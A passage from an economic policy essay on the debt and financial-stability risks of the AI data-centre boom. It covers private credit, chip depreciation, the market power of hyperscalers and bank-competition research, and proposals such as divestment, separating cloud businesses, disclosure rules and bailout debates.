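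Economists at the Boston Fed found that the banks had some protection. Most of their loans to these funds were short-term, and the funds had to repay the banks before their own investors got anything. The banks would lose money only in a severe recession, or if many of a fund's borrowers defaulted together. Smith worried that data centres could all get into trouble at once.

For example, a fund might have lent $10 billion, of which $6 billion came from its investors and $4 billion from banks. If 5% of its loans were to AI companies and none of that money was repaid, the investors would lose $500 million and the banks would lose nothing. If it lent only to AI companies and lost 70% of the $10 billion, the investors would lose their entire $6 billion and the banks would lose $1 billion.

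The main objection was that AI lending was still small. Aldasoro and colleagues counted just over $200 billion of private-credit loans to AI companies, almost 8% of all such loans. Only about a fifth of private-credit funds lent to AI companies, and these loans made up about 5% of the average fund's lending. Smith acknowledged that the danger did not yet look like 2008, but thought it was better to start worrying early.

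Some funds may be riskier than the average suggests. If the average includes the four fifths of funds with no AI loans, AI makes up about a quarter of lending at the remaining fifth. Aldasoro and colleagues also found that lenders charged AI companies 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark rate, almost the same as the 6.1 they charged other borrowers. The lenders may not have been charging enough for the risk that many AI loans could fail together.

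Private credit may also grow quickly. Aldasoro and colleagues estimated that its loans to AI companies could reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, Morgan Stanley expected private credit to provide about $800 billion for data centres between 2025 and 2028. Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning*, which covers the BIS's June report, reported that some funds that lend to AI companies have already had to sell assets because investors wanted their money back.

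Smith was right that AI would come to depend much more on debt, but the Bank of England and the ECB have found little sign that this could bring down British or euro-area banks. At the present scale, a crash would probably spread more like the telecom bust than the 2008 financial crisis, although regulators know less about private loans than they did about telecom bonds.

### Shorter-lived equipment and fewer owners

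Fibre and railway track kept much of their value to society after the companies that built them had failed, but AI chips will not last as long. Suppose $100 billion of data centres includes $25 billion of buildings that last 25 years and $75 billion of equipment that lasts six. If customers arrive five years late, the data centres have $32.5 billion of useful life left, made up of $20 billion in buildings and $12.5 billion in equipment. A $100 billion fibre network that lasts 25 years would have $80 billion left.

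Chips are therefore poor security for a loan. Van Nieuwerburgh compares loans secured on chips with aircraft leasing, but warns that chips become outdated much sooner. So far the hyperscalers have paid for much of their computing equipment themselves, while outside lenders have financed more of the buildings and power supply. So much of the loss on old chips would fall on the hyperscalers' shareholders. Lenders to neoclouds, and to SPVs that own chips, have less protection.

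The short life of chips also has an advantage, because a surplus of them disappears sooner than a surplus of fibre. If a company had twice as many servers as it needed and a sixth of them wore out each year, it would have no surplus after three years. Chip makers would suffer badly in the meantime, but they would not have to wait decades for new orders.

Ownership is also much more concentrated than it was in telecoms. Hundreds of telecom companies failed, and many had to sell their networks at once for whatever they could get. A hyperscaler with spare data centres can afford to keep them until demand recovers, which would help support prices.

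But a few companies now make decisions that used to be spread across an industry. If Amazon alone halved its planned 2026 spending, it would spend $110 billion less, which is almost as much as all American telecom companies invested in 2000, before adjusting for inflation. The other hyperscalers might well cut back at the same time, because several of them depend on the same two customers, OpenAI and Anthropic.

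## Would weakening market power make the system safer?

Large, protected profits help a hyperscaler repay its lenders if its data centres fail. They also fund the race to build those data centres and put companies that must borrow at a disadvantage. A government that reduced these profits would probably slow the race, but would also leave hyperscalers less money to absorb losses on what they had already built.

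### How self-financing keeps rivals out

Suppose a hyperscaler needs a return of 8% a year on a $10 billion data centre, or $800 million, while a newcomer has to pay its investors 15%, or $1.5 billion. The hyperscaler can raise its prices until it earns almost $1.5 billion a year without giving the newcomer a reason to build. The extra $700 million or so is rent, which can help pay for the next data centre.

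A gap this wide is realistic, since CoreWeave's bonds yielded 15% in October 2026. But part of that yield compensates lenders for the risk that CoreWeave will fail. That risk is a real cost, and breaking up CoreWeave's competitors would not remove it.

Some newcomers, known as neoclouds, have entered the market despite the barrier. *After the AI Crash*, a Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator paper (Ramzanali, 2026), reports that hyperscalers short of capacity have rented it from neoclouds, and that Nvidia has invested in most of the neoclouds. Newcomers therefore often need help from a much richer company to get started.

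### When banks lost their protection

Economists have long studied whether competition makes banks take more risk. Keeley (1988), in *Deposit insurance, risk, and market power in banking*, asked why American deposit insurance worked well for most of its fifty years and then ran into trouble in the early 1980s. Banks paid the same rate however much risk they took, so they had always had a reason to take risks. Keeley argued that they had once held back because limits on competition made a bank's charter, its licence to operate, very valuable, and a bank that failed would lose it.

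Suppose a bank's shareholders have $10 million invested in it and can make a bet that is equally likely to earn them $30 million or to ruin the bank. If the charter is worth nothing, the bet earns them $10 million on average, because the insurer covers any losses beyond their investment. If the charter is worth $50 million, ruin would cost them $60 million, so the bet loses them $15 million on average and they refuse it. If competition then cuts the charter's value to $10 million, the bet earns them $5 million on average and they accept it.

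Keeley tested the idea using data on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. Those with more valuable franchises held more capital and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors considered them safer.

Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, called the evidence on competition and bank risk "mixed" and argued that market power could also make banks riskier. A bank with little competition charges higher interest rates, which may lead its borrowers to take bigger risks.

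For example, a firm that borrows $100 might choose between a safe project that returns $120 and a risky one that returns $130 half the time and nothing otherwise. At 5% interest, it keeps $15 from the safe project and an average of $12.50 from the risky one, so it chooses the safe one. If the bank raises the rate to 15%, the firm keeps only $5 from the safe project but an average of $7.50 from the risky one, so it chooses the risky one and fails to repay the loan half the time.

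*Bank Competition, Risk, and Asset Allocations* (Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal, 2007) tested a fuller version of this theory on about 2,500 American banks and about 2,600 banks in 134 less industrialised countries. In both groups, banks in more concentrated markets had a higher estimated risk of failure and lent out a smaller share of their assets.

Concentration is a poor measure of competition, though, because strong banks may grow larger when a market opens. *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?* (Jiang, Levine and Lin, 2017) instead uses the dates on which American states let in banks from other states during the 1980s and 1990s. A bank near the border of a state whose banks had just been let in faced more new competition than one farther away, so the researchers could compare banks within the same state and year.

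In a study of 446 bank holding companies, share price volatility and losses on the worst trading days both rose by about 50% when a company moved from a low level of competition to a high one. Competition also reduced profits, pushed banks into less traditional business and led them to lend to more new customers.

In the nineteenth century, the minimum capital needed to open an American national bank jumped once a town passed a certain population. In *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability*, Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022) used that jump to compare otherwise similar towns. Where it was easier to open a bank, banks lent more and the local economy grew more, but banks also took more risk.

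These last two studies are the most convincing because they use rule changes that banks did not choose. They support Keeley's view that competition makes banks riskier, but Carlson and colleagues also found that protecting banks reduces lending and growth.

### What carries over to the hyperscalers

Like a bank with a valuable charter, Alphabet and Microsoft would lose a lot in bankruptcy, which may be one reason they have kept their debts small compared with their profits. But a bank can usually protect its charter by being cautious, whereas Google could lose its search business to a better chatbot without missing a debt payment. Protecting search may require a large and risky investment. Keeley's theory is therefore a reason to expect rich technology companies to be careful about debt, but it does not imply that they will be careful about building data centres.

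Boyd and de Nicoló's argument may apply to AI labs, which buy computing power from the hyperscalers much as firms borrow from banks. A lab that has promised very large minimum payments can survive only if it grows fast, so it may prefer a risky plan to a modest one. Cheaper computing power would reduce the pressure to take risks. But labs also sign huge contracts because they are ambitious, and nobody has tested whether high cloud prices make them take more risk.

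A hyperscaler is safer than a bank with the same amount of debt in two respects. It has no insured depositors, and its lenders charge more when it looks risky, as Oracle has found. It also cannot suffer a run like a bank's, because most of its bonds do not fall due for years.

However, regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money. Corbae and Levine's *Competition, Stability, and Efficiency in the Banking Industry* (2024) found in a model and in American data that competition makes banks more fragile. In the model, stricter limits on debt can offset this with very little effect on profits or lending, especially at banks whose managers care about the long run.

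Hyperscalers have no such limits. If stronger competition reduced Oracle's profits, no regulator could make it borrow less in response. A comparable rule might cap the leases a company has signed but not yet started at three years of its operating cash flow. Oracle would have to stop signing new leases, because those it has already signed but not started equal about eight years of its cash flow. Meta could continue for a while, since its total is about two years.

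### Selling the stakes in AI labs

Sharma wants antitrust authorities to make the largest technology companies give up their stakes in AI labs, so that the failure of one company would be less likely to bring down others. Sharma relies on a January 2025 FTC staff report about investments that labs repay by buying cloud services. These deals tie labs to companies they might otherwise displace and make it harder for new cloud providers to win the labs as customers.

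Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth $135 billion when OpenAI restructured in 2025. Emails from a court case between OpenAI and Elon Musk show that Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, doubted that OpenAI was close to a breakthrough. Scott's worst fear was that OpenAI would leave Azure for AWS. Sharma takes this as evidence that Microsoft invested partly to protect its cloud business, and argues that American merger guidelines already cover such minority stakes.

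Selling the stakes would not reduce the companies' profits from search, software and cloud computing, and could add to their reserves. Microsoft's stake, valued at $135 billion, would pay for more than nine months of the company's capital spending in 2026, before tax on the sale. It would probably raise less if Amazon and Google had to sell their stakes in Anthropic at the same time.

Ramzanali proposes that Congress ban suppliers from investing in their customers if such deals help to cause a crash. The suppliers could then return the money to their shareholders, many of whom might put it back into AI as part of a wider mix of investments. Labs would also have to win funding from investors who don't profit from selling them chips or computing power.

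Either proposal would leave the contracts in place. Microsoft has contracts worth about $295 billion with OpenAI and Anthropic, and it is building data centres to fulfil them. If OpenAI failed, Microsoft would lose a customer whether or not it owned any shares. Selling the stakes would therefore reduce, but not eliminate, the damage from a lab's failure, and it would make the financial system only slightly less safe.

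### Separating cloud computing from other businesses

Ramzanali also proposes "a Glass-Steagall for AI", named after the 1933 law that separated American commercial banks from investment banks. It would bar companies that develop AI models or software from owning data centres, chip businesses or cloud services. Amazon would separate from AWS, Microsoft from Azure, and Alphabet from Google Cloud. Ramzanali argues that monopoly rents from older businesses such as search now pay for speculation in AI, and that independent cloud companies would have less reason to subsidise it.

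Separating cloud businesses from their parent companies would remove one cause of overbuilding. A stand-alone Google Cloud would have no reason to build a loss-making data centre to protect Google's search business. It would also have to convince lenders that its own projects would be profitable, whereas lenders to Alphabet today can rely on advertising revenue.

But it would need those lenders much more. Google Cloud made an operating profit of $11.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, when Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on capex. If half of that was for Google Cloud, the unit spent $25.7 billion. Even if all of Alphabet's $8.4 billion of depreciation belonged to Google Cloud, the unit would have brought in only about $19.5 billion of cash, about $6 billion less than it spent. Google Services, meanwhile, would have plenty of cash but no data centres to fund.

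The rule could also lead companies to lease data centres instead of owning them. Meta is not on Ramzanali's list of companies to split, but it develops AI models, so a strict version of the rule would make it sell its data centres and rent them back. Its capital spending would fall sharply and its lease commitments would rise. The new owners would probably borrow heavily, as the Hyperion venture did.

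The history of Glass-Steagall offers limited support for separation. Ramzanali reports that some people think the 2008 crisis would have been milder if the law had remained strong. But Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two of the best-known casualties, were stand-alone investment banks, which the law allowed. Separation can stop losses from spreading inside a company, but a specialised company can still borrow too much.

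### Disclosure and limits on lending

Sarah Myers West is co-director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. In June 2026 she told the US Senate's banking committee that complex private deals were hiding technology companies' true financial health. In her *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, she asked Congress to investigate these deals and called for stronger oversight by financial regulators.

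Ramzanali's proposals are more specific. Public companies would have to disclose debts they shift to other entities, every data-centre financing deal would be made public, and Congress would ban large debt deals that hide where the money comes from.

Disclosure would help lenders tell safe borrowers from risky ones. Suppose lenders expect to lose 1% a year on loans to one company and 5% on loans to another, but cannot tell which is which. They might charge both 3% to cover the losses. If they could see each company's guarantees and leases, they would charge the safer one 1% and the riskier one 5%. The riskier one would then probably build less. Disclosure would also leave the companies' established profits in place to absorb losses.

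The main danger is that lenders might panic if companies revealed large hidden commitments during a slump, so it would be better to require disclosure while borrowing is still easy. Instead, American regulators have relaxed some rules. *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission in effect exempted certain data-centre bonds from important requirements.

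Regulators could also limit how much banks, insurers and pension funds lend to AI companies. International rules already cap a bank's exposure to any one group of connected borrowers, generally at 25% of its core capital. But a bank with $100 billion of core capital could still lend $20 billion to each of five separate companies that all depended on OpenAI. A limit on total AI lending would deal with that, if regulators could agree on which loans to count.

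Such a limit would protect lenders, but by making loans scarcer it would also strengthen the richest companies. Microsoft can build with its own cash, while a neocloud has to borrow. Some borrowing would also move to private funds outside the rules. Myers West opposes a Department of Labor proposal that would let American retirement plans put more money into private credit, and rejecting it would at least avoid adding to workers' exposure.

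A moratorium would have a similar drawback. Balanced Economy's *Big Finance and Big Tech are Looting the AI Boom* calls for governments to pause approvals of large data centres, break up concentrated ownership and disclose who invests in them. A pause would slow the race, but it would also make existing data centres scarcer and therefore more profitable for the companies that own them.

### What smaller profits would do

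If competition or a court order reduced a hyperscaler's profits, the company would have to borrow more to keep building at the same pace. If Google Services had made 10% less profit in the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's pre-tax profit would have been $3.9 billion lower, and its free cash flow would have been about −$13.0 billion instead of −$9.1 billion. Alphabet would have had to cut its capital spending by about 8% to avoid the extra borrowing.

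Alphabet could easily afford the debt. Borrowing $3.9 billion a quarter for a year at 4.80% would add about $750 million to its annual interest, less than 2% of its operating profit in that one quarter. The same loss of income would hurt Oracle much more.

*Competition and Risk Taking in Banking* describes a model in which thinner margins make banks lend more carefully but leave them less stable, because they have less profit to absorb losses and may build up less spare capital. A hyperscaler with weaker profits might likewise choose its data centres more carefully and still be more likely to fail.

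Less investment would not necessarily harm society. If Google lost the $3.9 billion through lower prices, advertisers would keep that money and could invest it themselves. If the hyperscalers are building too much, a modest cut would be an improvement. But AWS has sold out its capacity into 2028, so a cut could leave customers without computing power they are willing to pay for.

Much depends on how a government weakens market power. In the simple contest between five companies, reducing the prize from $1,000 billion to $800 billion cuts total spending from $800 billion to $640 billion. Keeping the prize at $1,000 billion but doubling the number of companies to ten raises total spending to $900 billion and leaves each company with $10 billion instead of $40 billion. Making search less profitable would give Google less to defend, whereas helping more companies enter the AI race might lead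 to more building by companies less able to absorb losses.

Reducing Alphabet's profits in 2027 would not cancel any of its $924 billion of purchase commitments. It would be safer for governments to limit new commitments and require disclosure first, then reduce the companies' market power once they owe less. But the companies may keep adding commitments while governments wait, and never reach that point.

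### Would a government step in?

In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said she hoped the federal government might guarantee financing for chips and data centres. Ramzanali reports that OpenAI's leaders backed away from the remark after a public backlash and that the White House rejected the idea. That same month, the bank J.P. Morgan estimated how much each part of the financial system could contribute to $5 trillion of AI infrastructure. It labelled the remaining $1.4 trillion "Need for Alternative Capital/Government".

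In October 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, dismissed the idea that the AI boom posed "systemic" risks, according to *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears* (Ruberry, 2026). A few days later he said that the Treasury was monitoring AI debt but was not worried about the high yields on some of it, because neoclouds were only a small part of the industry, according to *新云厂商将迎倒闭潮？* (卞, 2026). Hepp's map supports Bessent's point about size, since loans to neoclouds secured on chips and other assets make up only about 3% of the total. But the map gives little information about Oracle or about projects whose tenants are AI labs.

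According to Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, Bessent also told AI companies in September that the government could not "absolve you of responsibility". Bessent's remark was about legal liability for harm caused by AI, so it does not rule out government help with the companies' debts.

Some critics believe a bailout has already begun. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer use a distinction that the law professor Cheryl Block drew after the savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s. An overt bailout gives a company cash or guarantees, while a covert one helps it through looser rules, tax relief or protection from competition. They call the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which the Senate passed in November 2026, a covert bailout because it would make data centres and their power supply easier to build. Raskin (2026), in *Comments from the Editors*, also describes the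 bill as the start of an AI bailout.

"Bailout" is a poor description of this bill, because faster permits make construction cheaper but do not repay a lender when a data centre has no customers. If the companies are overbuilding, the bill could increase the eventual losses.

Myers West's examples include the use of federal land and a $1 billion federal loan to restart a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island, which will supply Microsoft's data centres. According to Ramzanali, about forty states also subsidise data centres. In Missouri, a project that invests $25 million and creates ten jobs can avoid all state and local sales taxes. Avoiding an 8% sales tax on $7.5 billion of equipment would save $600 million. These subsidies encourage construction, but they are small compared with the roughly $730 billion that the four largest hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026.

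Writers on both the left and the right oppose an open rescue. On the right, Horowitz (2026) warns in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* that Washington is drifting back towards the "too big to fail" doctrine of 2008. On the left, Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argue in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* that Democrats should refuse any rescue of the industry.

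Such opposition may not last through a crisis. In September 2008 the House of Representatives rejected a $700 billion bank rescue. Share prices plunged, and the House passed a revised version four days later.

If lenders come to expect a rescue, they will lend more cheaply and check borrowers less carefully. Suppose they would charge a company 7% interest if they expected no government support, but 5% if they did. On $100 billion of debt, that expectation would save the company $2 billion a year, even if the government had promised nothing. AI companies would then have something like the insurance that, in Keeley's account, encouraged banks to gamble.

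The government could also buy shares in AI companies. Kyrylenko (2026), in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, objects that this would concentrate power in Washington. Sharma thinks it would inflate the bubble and weaken market discipline. Ramzanali opposes bailouts too, but says that if the government does help a company, the public should get something in return, such as shares. If the government bought shares during a boom, it would add to the money going into AI, but if it demanded them in return for emergency help, the existing shareholders would pay for that help.

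Ramzanali would also let public bodies buy data centres from bankrupt neoclouds and SPVs, and use them to provide computing power for research. The public bodies would have to avoid pushing up the price, because overpaying would bail out the lenders.

### Keeping the cloud running

A government might feel forced to act even if no bank was in danger, because hospitals, shops, banks and public offices run on AWS, Azure and Google Cloud. A fault at AWS in October 2025 disrupted banks, apps and government websites in several countries. Fewer than 1% of customers switch providers in a normal year, so they could not quickly move elsewhere if one closed.

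But a company can go bankrupt without switching off its services. WorldCom carried a large share of internet traffic when it failed in 2002, and kept its network running throughout its bankruptcy. AWS makes almost $18 billion in operating profit a quarter, so its creditors would have a strong reason to keep it open or sell it to someone who would.

Suppose a cloud company owed $300 billion and its business was worth $200 billion. Its shareholders could lose everything and its lenders a third of their money while the data centres stayed open under new owners. The government might have to lend the company money for wages and electricity so that customers kept their service during the changeover, on condition that the company repaid this loan before its older debts.

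It would be harder if the company could not separate its ordinary cloud services from loss-making AI projects. Sharma suggests a solution for the electricity industry, where two American companies, Dominion Energy and NextEra, have proposed a $420 billion merger that depends partly on demand from data centres. Sharma wants regulators to consider a "ring-fence" between the regulated electricity business and the speculative data-centre business, so that households don't pay for losses on data centres.

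A similar ring-fence around ordinary cloud services would stop lenders to AI projects from claiming those services' cash and equipment. The lenders would then charge more, because they could no longer rely on cloud profits for repayment.

Britain has designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, and Ramzanali wants the United States to do the same for cloud computing. Lenders might treat this designation as a guarantee of a rescue, though it isn't one, unless the government explained in advance how it would keep the services running while investors took their losses.
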